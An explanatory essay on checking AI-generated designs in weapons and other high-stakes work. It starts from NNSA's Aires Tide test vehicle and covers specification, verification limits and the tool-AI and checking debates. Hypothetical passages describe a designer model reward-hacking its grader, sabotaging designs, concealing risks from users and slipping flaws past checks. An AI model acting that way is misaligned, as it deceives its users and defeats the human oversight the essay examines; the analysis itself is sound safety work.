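# Checking that an AI-generated design does only what was intended, in weapons and other high-stakes work

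## AI as a designer of weapons and other dangerous things

Engineers, programmers and chemists now ask AI systems for finished part shapes, programs, molecules and plans. Some of this work goes into weapons or other objects that can kill people if the design is wrong. Checking an AI-generated design means finding out, before anyone builds it or relies on it, whether it does what its users wanted and nothing else. Most of the methods are older than modern AI and come from fields such as aircraft certification and software verification. Aires Tide, an eleven-foot metal cone from the American nuclear weapons programme, is a recent and fairly mild example of the problem.

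### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a flight test vehicle, an instrumented body that records the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and a production plant in Kansas City made it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains US warheads. NNSA head Brandon Williams explained how they made it in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026).

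In his War on the Rocks account, the engineers began by giving a commercial AI model the requirements for the vehicle and its payloads, and the model returned thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer, narrowed these down, and the engineers and the model refined the remaining options over repeated rounds. People made the final choice and confirmed that the design matched the original requirements and was good enough for weapons work.

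The AI tools designed the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where the sensors and power connections sit, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that engineers connected the AI to the team's simulation tools. If an engineer wanted a structure that would hold the payload in place without letting it heat up, the AI ran simulations, compared the results and presented a range of options. So the engineers got at least some of their evidence for choosing between designs through the system that had proposed them.

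Sandia then tested the design in its wind tunnels, and in May 2026 the team dropped two vehicles by balloon from about 32,000 feet over an army proving ground in Utah. NNSA (2026) announced these as "two successful flight tests of Aires Tide". Both vehicles were smaller versions, and the team recovered only one. The eleven-foot version was to be displayed on the National Mall in Washington, and the laboratories do not seem to have published any account of it flying, in May or since. A fall from 32,000 feet is also much gentler than re-entry from space. Vigil (2026) reported in *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* that Sandia used a sounding rocket, a research rocket that climbs and falls back without going into orbit, to collect re-entry vibration data for designing parts of a new nuclear weapon. Sandia National Laboratories called Aires Tide a concept demonstrator,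 not a production model. A balloon drop is a sensible first test for a demonstrator, but it gives little evidence about how a full-size vehicle would perform in real use.

The public figures concern money and time, and they do not quite agree. NNSA claims the product was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to produce than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories reported that the work took five months instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster, and Williams put the saving at perhaps tenfold per flight test. These figures may measure different things. Much less is public about the quality of the design. The two announcements and the SIGNAL interview omit the requirements, the number of options that failed, and the measurements from the drops. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the project reviewed the design, or whether anyone searched it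 for features that nobody had requested. Some of this information is presumably classified, and the checks may have been thorough, but outsiders cannot tell.

NNSA says publicly that human judgment stays "firmly at the center". Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory and criticizes its weapons work, wants the laboratories to make such commitments specific, with rules on when staff may use AI, independent verification, a written record of uncertainty, and someone who answers for a wrong recommendation. Someone could find these requests reasonable without sharing the group's view of nuclear weapons. The value of a person's judgment in approving a design depends on what that person was able to check.

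### From a test vehicle towards weapons

Williams says explicitly that Aires Tide is not a weapon, but also that the method is heading towards weapons work. The Genesis Mission, the federal AI and supercomputing programme behind the project, is meant to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. Seven of the 26 challenges that the Energy Department has set for Genesis concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

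Commercial models entered the laboratories with a milder stated purpose. The partnership that Los Alamos and OpenAI announced in January 2025 was to focus on "reducing the risk of nuclear war" and securing nuclear materials, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*. By August, OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three weapons laboratories share (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Work on Aires Tide began that October, and SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3, among the project's tools. One of the people involved was surprised at how fast colleagues came to depend on the model, according to a Vox report excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong.

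Livermore has a second AI designer, also funded by NNSA, which works on fuel capsules for fusion experiments. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes the system, MADA, as a conversation among several AI agents. One works backwards from a goal to a design, another manages the computing jobs, and another handles the simulations. A machine-learning model that imitates the physics supplies estimates. The system can improve a design on its own. *AI speeds up fusion target design*, in Nuclear Engineering International, describes a demonstration in which a language model took a hand-drawn sketch and a request in ordinary language, wrote the full simulation input, ran thousands of simulations and produced a novel capsule design.

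MADA's developers also see it as a first step towards AI systems that would control fusion power plants, which is a different job from design. An AI system that designs a thing finishes its work before the thing is built. A system that operates the thing makes choices while it runs, and one that advises a commander influences whether anyone uses it at all. Public worry about AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about operating and advising. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American that people immediately think of an autonomous system deciding to launch, which nobody in government is proposing. A grammar tool that tidies a policy memo is at the harmless end of his scale, and Genesis falls somewhere in between.

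The limits now in force follow the same line. Williams reserves decisions about using nuclear weapons for the President while welcoming AI in the design and building of warheads. OpenAI's contracts with the Defense Department rule out directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither limit deals much with design. Design does allow more time for checking than the other two jobs, because people can examine a drawing for weeks before anyone builds from it. The problem of checking an AI-generated design is whether those people can find what is wrong with it.

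### Intent, correctness and innocuity

An *output* is anything an AI system produces that a person may act on, such as the geometry of Aires Tide. The *designer model* is the AI model that produced it. The *user* is the person or organisation that asked for the output and decides whether to act on it. The *specification* is the written record of what the output must and must not do.

Aviation has a useful way of classifying what can be wrong with a product. It grew out of a December 2015 workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, where specialists looked for a small set of properties that would together be enough to justify approving equipment or software for an aircraft. They settled on three. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA memorandum that is explanatory and not official guidance, defines them.

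A product has *Intent* when "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". The desired behaviour is what the product's stakeholders have said they need, and the defined intended behaviour is the specification that records it.

*Correctness* means that the product matches that record. The implementation must be "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior, under foreseeable operating conditions", which include the known abnormal ones.

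*Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation that the record does not require must have "no unacceptable impact", meaning it must not compromise the safety assessment.

A program that lands an aircraft, for example, lacks intent if its specification omits crosswinds. It lacks correctness if the specification covers crosswinds but the program mishandles them. It lacks innocuity if it handles everything properly but still contains an old test routine that can release the brakes.

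This scheme is harder to apply to AI-generated designs in two ways. The working group assumed that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and it let applicants state this assumption without defending it. The assumption is easier to accept for a familiar kind of landing system than for a design valued because no engineer would have come up with it. Innocuity also requires someone to separate the parts the specification calls for from the parts it doesn't. When a model has generated an entire shape or program, nobody may be able to say what each part is for.

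Holloway explains the logic of approval with an imaginary oracle called Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn confirms that a product has all three properties, an official can approve it while knowing nothing about who built it or how. Without such an oracle, officials also need to understand how the product was made, which is hard when a model designed it. Lin, discussing the assessment of possible attacks, warned in Scientific American that many people think AI is an oracle that can tell them the truth, "and it can't". His warning is relevant here because there is some temptation to let the designer model fill Quinn's role.

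### Understanding and verifying

In War on the Rocks, Williams compares Aires Tide with Tallboy, a British bomb of the Second World War whose design depended on the talent of one engineer, Barnes Wallis. Aires Tide didn't depend on such an engineer, and Williams counts that as progress, since talented engineers are scarce. But Wallis could presumably have explained why his design worked.

*Understanding* an output means being able to explain why it works and predict what it does in untested conditions. *Verifying* an output means establishing that it meets its specification, with or without understanding it. A workshop can verify that an oddly shaped bracket carries a load by hanging weights on it, without ever learning why the shape is strong. The workshop would still know little about how the bracket behaves in extreme cold. Conversely, an engineer may understand a bracket's design completely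 and fail to notice that the supplier used the wrong alloy.

Much of the checking in the later stages of a project is verification, which can show whether an output meets its specification but not whether the specification asked for the right thing. Verification can also miss a *hidden function* unless the specification forbids it in terms that someone can test. A hidden function is something an output does, by accident or by design, that the user did not ask for and has not noticed.

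### Four ways to get something other than what was wanted

Turner's structure for holding a payload and keeping it cool is a convenient example. The failures below are hypothetical, and nobody has reported any of them in Aires Tide.

The model may make an unintentional error, producing an incorrect design from a sound request. For example, it might take a metal's heat conductivity from an outdated table, so the payload runs hot. Tri-Valley CAREs fears similar errors in safety paperwork, where a tool that relies on old records or misstates a requirement could leave workers with the wrong protective equipment.

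Sometimes a design meets every line of its specification but not the engineers' intent, because the request left something out. For example, engineers might ask for a mount that is strong and stays cool, without writing down that a technician must be able to remove the payload. The model could then return a strong, cool mount with the payload sealed inside. Oscar Hernandez of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose team used Google's AlphaEvolve system to improve scientific programs, said in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, "How you ask AI to accomplish a goal matters a lot."

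His team also made correctness a priority in scoring AlphaEvolve's programs, because a score for speed alone would have favoured programs that were fast but wrong. A less obvious failure of the same kind occurs when a model has learned to score well with the grader instead of doing what the user wants. Suppose a simulation grades every mount and underestimates the heating of thin ribs. A model trained against that simulation will drift towards thin ribs, and its mounts will score well but run hot, even if nobody intends this. Even without such training, anyone who picks the best of several thousand options by simulated score is more likely than usual to pick one that the simulation overrates.

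The last possibility is sabotage. The mount passes the tests its users are likely to run but fails in use, either because the model was pursuing an aim of its own or because somebody had tampered with the model or the design file. According to the Vox report in van der Weij's notes, an OpenAI representative brought the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort. The laboratories run the model on computers with no connection to outside networks. These precautions make theft and later tampering harder, but they don't show what training had already put into the model. Turner told SIGNAL Media that sharing design files among the sites was one of the project's real difficulties, and a file could change during any transfer.

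A user who finds an overheated payload may not be able to tell what caused it, but the cause affects which checks are worth running. Honest errors occur regardless of which tests the user runs, so more testing tends to find more of them. However, no amount of testing against a specification will reveal a requirement that was left out of it. Flaws that a model learned from its grader tend to be ones the grader doesn't detect, so running the same simulation again will miss them again. A saboteur who knows which tests the user runs can put the fault where those tests won't find it.

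## Why an output must be checked, and whether checking is easier than designing

People accept most AI outputs without checking them. This is often sensible because a mistake would do little harm, as when a bad restaurant recommendation ruins one evening. The argument for checking an output before acting on it depends on three premises, which hold much more for some outputs than for others.

### The argument for checking first

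Acting on a bad output can cause irreversible harm. Doctors can't always undo the damage from a toxic molecule, and nobody can undo the explosion of a weapon in storage. When mistakes are easy to recover from, trying the output is a good way to check it. A programmer can run a faulty program on a spare machine, then wipe the machine and start again. The Aires Tide balloon drops were similar. If one had failed, the team would presumably have lost little more than a vehicle.

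The user also can't foresee everything the output will do. This premise is weak when the model only saves time, as when an engineer asks for a bracket she could have drawn herself. It is much stronger when the user wants the model to find designs that people would miss, because someone who could trace every consequence of such a design would have less reason to ask for it.

Finally, the designer model may not share the user's aims, either because it learned to satisfy a grader or because somebody tampered with it. People disagree most about this premise, and checking can be justified without it, because unintentional errors also kill people. But whether the premise is true greatly affects how far a user can rely on a check that has worked well in the past.

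### What a check is worth

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs carry a serious hidden function, and a user's check misses a tenth of these but never flags a sound output. Out of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 carry a hidden function, and the check catches 900 of them. It passes the other 100 and all 99,000 sound outputs, so about 0.1% of the passed outputs still carry a hidden function.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the stakes. Let B be the benefit of acting on a sound output and L the loss from acting on one with a hidden function. Acting on everything that passed gains 99,000 × B and loses 100 × L, so it does more good than harm only if L is less than 990 times B. More generally, if a fraction p of outputs carry a hidden function and the check misses a fraction m of those, acting on everything that passes does more good than harm when L/B is below (1 − p)/(p × m).

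| Hidden functions the check misses | Passed outputs that still carry one | Acting pays if the loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (same as no check) | 1% | 99 times the benefit |
| Half | 0.5% | 198 times the benefit |
| A tenth | 0.1% | 990 times the benefit |
| A hundredth | 0.01% | 9,900 times the benefit |

With the one-in-ten check, a part that saves a workshop $10,000 is worth using if a hidden function would cause less than $9.9 million in damage. A ruined machine would cost less than that, but a crash that kills passengers would probably cost more.

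False alarms affect this limit much less. If the check also rejected 5% of sound outputs, the limit would fall only from 990 to about 940. The main effect of false alarms is that the user discards sound work.

The calculation uses averages, so it suits a user who can absorb an occasional loss. A laboratory that acts on 1,000 passed outputs has about a 64% chance of acting on at least one with a hidden function. If that one would destroy the laboratory, the profit on the other 999 would not make up for it.

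The miss rate is also less stable than it appears in the table. A team usually estimates it by running the check on outputs with known faults, so the estimate is reliable only for similar faults. If a designer model can identify the 10% of hidden functions that the check misses, and uses only those, the miss rate rises from 10% to 100% even though the check hasn't changed, and the limit falls back to 99.

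Something similar can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs carry a hidden function. The check catches nine, and the user sends them back to the model with a note of what the check found. If the model repairs six and changes the other three just enough to pass, the user ends up with four bad outputs instead of one. The limit drops from 990 to 249.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this effect for checks on a model's internal reasoning. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay last updated in 2025, he argues that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The same reasoning applies to checks on outputs, but it doesn't show how much the training will make bad outputs harder to detect, which presumably varies a lot with the check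 and the training.

### Tool AI

The debate over whether people could safely take advice from a very capable AI is older than today's models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces his argument.

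Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his general description, a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely side effects and the next-best options. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

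Karnofsky granted that a tool might misread the question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about a result in the world. He also thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and explain why, and people would decide whether to do so.

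Aires Tide roughly followed this pattern, but its AI also ran simulations to compare the options, so calculating and acting were already less clearly separated than in Karnofsky's example.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) mostly argues that the short description of a tool leaves a lot out, including how the tool searches for an answer. No program can score every possible action, and even Google Maps presumably takes shortcuts. Yudkowsky compares the problem to a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of moves will do, but researchers needed about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. On harder problems, a model will return a good answer that happened to be easy for its search to find. Some features of a design will therefore come from the search rather than the request, and someone must check that these features are harmless.

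Answers can also be hard to explain. A full explanation of a pawn move by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also imagined a model that supplies a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, when people can't even confirm that the protein folds as predicted. That example is somewhat dated, because laboratories can now predict and measure the shapes of many proteins, but finding out whether one cures cancer still takes clinical trials.

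Yudkowsky argues that if users require every plan to be understandable, they must also score the explanations, and the obvious ways of scoring them go wrong. Scoring the model on whether its predictions come true may favor a gloomy prediction that comes true because it discourages the patient, while scoring it on whether the patient ends up better off may favor a false explanation that leads to a good choice.

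In the comments under Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky said he did not mean to completely deny that tools were safer. Another commenter thought that driving directions were probably fine, but that people who followed large, complicated plans without understanding them could unknowingly help a model take over the world. The benefit of a tool seems to be mainly the pause before anyone acts, which is worth much less if the user has no check to run during it.

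In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later gave a more detailed account of how a user could get designs without the manipulation. He starts with how a developer scores advice. Suppose a bracket is worth $10,000 to a client. The client accepts it 60% of the time if the description mentions that it may crack in the cold, and 90% of the time if the description leaves this out. If the developer scores the model by results, the frank description scores $6,000 on average and the other scores $9,000, so training favours leaving out the risk. If the developer instead scores the results assuming the client accepts, both descriptions score $10,000 and the model gains nothing by hiding the risk.

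Drexler would also divide the design work among several components. One turns a conversation into a technical specification, while others generate, simulate and score candidate designs. Further screening follows before anyone builds the result. None of these components has the task of steering the world towards some outcome. He regards human oversight as part of the job, since a design is meant to give people what they want. He also expects models that predict human disapproval to help catch bad side effects early.

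This is probably the best argument that even a very capable designer could be safe to use, but it depends on how developers build the designer. Drexler warns that competition may favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them, and that a design people think they want can still do harm. Developers who train models on users' ratings partly reward the models for getting their output accepted, which his scoring rule is meant to avoid. A user who buys access to a commercial model usually can't tell how closely the developer followed that rule.

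### Whether people can check a decisive output

Yudkowsky later argued that checking fails for the outputs that matter most. The MIRI essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, and *pivotal* outputs, which are powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He argues that if people can't already do such a thing themselves, the AI's plan must use facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan will do from their own knowledge. If they could work it out, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check and then safely use.

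He compares the situation to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with the correct drawings, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws nobody had discovered yet.

The comparison supports the point about understanding better than the point about checking. The thirteenth-century owner could verify the machine's main function by running it and feeling the cold air. Finding out what else it does would be much harder. Even engineers who understood air conditioners used chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants in them for about four decades before chemists worked out, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

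Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking, and clearly overconfident, because checking work is far easier than producing it in almost every field of research.

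For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to have one, and physicists can confirm that general relativity fits the evidence far more easily than they could have invented it. Running experiments to see whether someone else's quantum computer works is much easier than building one. Christiano attaches conditions to some of his examples. He says checking software is easier than writing it if the checker can use the program, get clear explanations and see good tests.

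His examples are persuasive about whether a thing works, but less so about rare or well-hidden faults, which can go unnoticed for years even in honest work. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, although the proof was short enough to read in an afternoon.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more formal objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Many people's intuition about checking comes from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, such as guessing a password. Solutions to these problems are easy to check by definition, so they don't show that checking is easy in general.

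His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but checking solutions is impossible in general, because no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Christiano replied in the comments that the user doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. A user who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely taller can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, the user can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt, and a designer who wants to be helpful can easily write one that does.

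Wentworth thought this would fail against an opponent. The checker has to be right about *all* inputs, he argued, because someone who wants to deceive the checker can look for the one case it misjudges. Such a program would look as though it obviously halted, so nobody would send it back. He added that peer review seems easier than research only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence.

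Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming one. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, because someone can demonstrate the attack. This is why he considers it so important to use other AI systems as critics. As evidence, he cited a contest for C programs with deliberately hidden misbehaviour, where laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once it was pointed out.

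The lack of counterexamples did not reassure Wentworth, because people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to recognise. Christiano responded by looking at areas where events eventually show whether there was a flaw, as when an attack on a program succeeds.

Another commenter raised what may be the most important problem for a user, which is that fixing each flaw an AI critic points out and asking again never establishes that the last flaw is gone. When the critic has no more objections, the user has only indirect evidence that the output does exactly what she asked for, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the critic is and whether it is trying.

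In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that most of their disagreement about AI was about whether checking solutions is generally easy. Christiano rejected this description of his view. Some of their disagreement seems to come from considering different stakes. A "meaningful chance" of catching a bad output may be enough for a research programme, which produces thousands of results and can retract the wrong ones. But if that chance is one in two, the acceptable loss under the earlier calculation is at most 198 times the benefit, and a single irreversible output could easily cause a greater loss.

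Christiano is confident about checking, but not about AI in general. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that catastrophically risky AI systems could plausibly exist soon, and that people probably won't reach a strong consensus about this until such systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year. Even if people did agree, he thinks there is a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. Even a feasible check doesn't help developers who don't run it, or who train their models against it.

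### Doing X and doing nothing else

Much of this disagreement reflects a difference between two kinds of claim. One demonstration is enough to show that a program can sort a list, but the claim that a program never deletes a file covers every input and every condition under which the program might run, and a single exception makes the claim false. The claim that a design does what the user asked and nothing else is of this second kind. A user needs it to rule out, say, a working fusion generator whose design also makes it easy to build a bomb.

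Testing every possible input is rarely feasible. A program that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and most programs accept far more than one number.

Even so, some claims about every part of an output are cheap to check. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a good example in the 1970s. Suppose a model multiplies two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a table C that it claims is their product. The ordinary way of redoing the work takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check is much shorter:

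1. Choose a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, after the model has handed over C.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ, and otherwise repeat with a new r.

A correct C always passes, apart from rounding errors, while a wrong C passes each round with a probability of at most one half. If C is wrong, then D, the difference between the true product and C, has at least one row with a non-zero entry. When D is multiplied by r, that entry is multiplied by one digit of r. With the other digits fixed, changing this digit from zero to one changes the row's total, so at most one of its two values can make the total zero and hide the error.

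The probability that a wrong table passes all 20 rounds is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. Each round takes about three million multiplications, so the whole check takes about 60 million, roughly a seventeenth of the number needed to recompute the product. For tables ten times as wide, that fraction is about ten times smaller.

The error bound holds even if a wrong table is built, with knowledge of the method, to pass the check, because the designer model has to commit to C before anyone chooses the random digits. The miss rate stays below one in a million as long as the model can't predict the digits. If it could, it could easily construct a wrong table that passes every round. In the earlier calculation, that miss rate would raise the limit on the loss from 990 times the benefit to about 100 million times.

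Matrix multiplication is an unusually favourable case for checking because the specification determines every number in the output, so a correct table can't contain anything extra. A specification for a mount or a program usually leaves most of the details open, and any of them could contain a hidden function. Freivalds' check also can't show whether A and B were the right tables to multiply.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any checking method can do for programs in general. It concerns *semantic* properties, which are about what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can always give a correct yes-or-no answer, for every program, about whether the program has it.

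No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send a command to release an aircraft's brakes. If one could, an engineer could use it to find out whether any other program Q ever halts. The engineer would write a new program that runs Q with its commands disconnected and sends the release command once Q has halted. The checker's result for the new program would then show whether Q halts. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program.

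Rice's theorem does not rule out a verifier that never approves a false claim. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) defines a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and a claim about it, and answers "true" or "don't know". A verifier is *sound* if the claim holds whenever it answers "true", and *precise* if it answers "true" whenever the claim holds. For the properties that Rice's theorem covers, no verifier can be both, but one can be sound. For example, a verifier that always answered "don't know" would be sound, although useless.

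A user can therefore treat "don't know" as a rejection. If a sound verifier recognises only a tenth of good programs, the model has to write about ten good programs for each one the user accepts, which may be acceptable when it writes them in minutes. The rule also formally supports Christiano's practice of sending back anything that isn't obvious. Under this rule, a program counts as obvious only if a sound procedure has confirmed it, so looking safe isn't enough. The user still has to trust the verifier and to have written down the right property.

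Cousot and colleagues also compare verification with *analysis*, in which a program has to find true claims about another program rather than check a claim it is given. They prove that analysis is strictly harder when the list of possible claims is infinite. Any analyser can be turned into an equally powerful verifier, but no general method does the reverse. This suggests that a user should ask the designer model for a claim about what its program does as well as the program itself, because checking a stated claim is easier than discovering what the program does. Checking is easier still if the model also has to supply a proof.

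Some authors draw much stronger conclusions from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. He answers the objection that real computers are finite by noting that checking a finite machine can be possible in principle but take far too long.

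His result is about certifying any system, including systems that rewrite themselves. A user who checks one finished output has an easier task, because the output does not change and the user can reject anything too hard to check, even though some of what is rejected may be correct. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that Rice's theorem does not apply to the structure of a program, such as its length. A checker can therefore easily confirm that a program contains no loops and no calls to itself, which in a simple enough programming language guarantees that it halts.

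Refusing whatever the checker can't settle has a drawback, and part of it is unavoidable. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define those terms. *Safe* means the system never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". *Trusted* means people assume it is safe. An *AGI* has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. A later version of the paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better.

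The proof uses a program designed to contradict the system, S. The program runs S to check whether the program itself always halts. If S reports that it does, the program runs forever. If S gives any other answer, the program stops at once. A report that the program halts would therefore be false, so a safe S must give another answer, and the program halts. Anyone who assumes that S is safe can prove this by the same reasoning, but S can never report it.

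Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other semantic properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Even a system that always finishes its work, and whose stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the truth, must abstain on some program that provably halts at least 99% of the time. Training a new system to handle that program doesn't solve the problem, because someone can build another such program around the new system.

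The theorem does not show that powerful AI must be dangerous, because "safe" here means only that a system never states a falsehood, and such a system could still do terrible things. It also does not show that people reason better than machines, since the human proof depends on the assumption that the system is safe, which might be wrong. The paper notes that its examples are worst cases and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A user's mount or landing program is unlikely to contain a question about its own checker, and she can reject one that does.

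## Stating what an output must do and must never do

Before anyone can verify an output, the user has to specify what she wants, and she can easily leave something out.

### The fusion generator

John Wentworth described an omission of this kind in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). He imagines asking GPT-N, a future language model, for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works as requested, so he publishes the plans, and soon everyone has cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes. Other people eventually work this out, and by then nobody can withdraw the plans.

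Wentworth thinks the problem in this story is that safety depends on the user asking the right questions. The model is neither hostile nor mistaken. He argues that people don't fully know what they want, and that the dangers of a complicated design are much less obvious to them than those of a table saw. He prefers the approach of table saws that stop when the blade touches skin, because the designer has dealt with the danger once for every user.

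Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that it seemed too obvious to be worth saying that nothing is guaranteed never to cause harm. He wanted an argument that the risk was large, or that working on it would do a lot of good. He also pointed out that people who think tool AI is safer usually mean that it wouldn't work against its users, which the generator story doesn't contradict.

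Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft, possibly the B-52, whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He argued that the original layout made such mistakes practically inevitable, and that users of a powerful AI will likewise keep asking for dangerous things unless the system itself evaluates whether its outputs are safe. If the designer handles a danger, the risk of a mistake arises once, but if users have to handle it, the risk arises with every use.

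Shah found this clearer but still too strong. He suspected accident rates had been falling for centuries as people came to understand accidents better, and he saw no reason this couldn't continue with help from AI. In terms of the dice, people would roll less and less often, so the total number of rolls would stay limited.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of a disastrous oversight is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If people instead halve the risk each year, starting from 1%, the total chance stays below 2% however long they continue. But accident rates have fallen partly because people could learn from accidents, and any lesson learned from publishing a bomb design would come too late. Wentworth's remedy also has a weakness, because a user who doubts the model's aims can't rely on it to evaluate its own work.

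Aircraft makers have a partial solution that doesn't depend on the customer's imagination. In the scheme Holloway explains, the desired behaviour includes constraints from regulations and from a safety assessment, in which specialists systematically look for ways the product could cause harm. Those specialists might well have asked the question about the bomb. Such an assessment would probably work less well for a device so new that nobody has experience of how it fails.

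### Always and never

US policy requires a nuclear weapon to always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never to detonate in any other environment or for any other reason, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook. Engineers call this "always/never". The "never" half covers accidents, equipment failures, human mistakes and malicious intent, according to *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' announcement of a documentary on the subject.

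The requirements for what a weapon must do and what it must never do conflict. A weapon that could not detonate at all would meet the "never" requirement but fail the other. Sandia engineer Jason Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, notes that anything engineers add to prevent an accidental detonation might also stop the weapon from working when the President wants it to. The Army resisted an extra safety device on missile warheads for this reason in the late 1950s.

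The U.S. Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) states that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee, so it sets numerical limits for what must never happen. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each credible accident. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

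It took officials years to settle on this wording. By the late 1960s, Weaver writes, some agencies calculated the probability of a detonation given an accident, while others included the probability of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to one year or a lifetime, so people could not agree on whether a design met its limit. Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, set the definitions in 1968, and the current limits are essentially his. The definitions make a large difference. For an imaginary stockpile of 5,000 weapons, a limit of one in a billion for each weapon allows a probability of about one in 200,000 for the whole stockpile.

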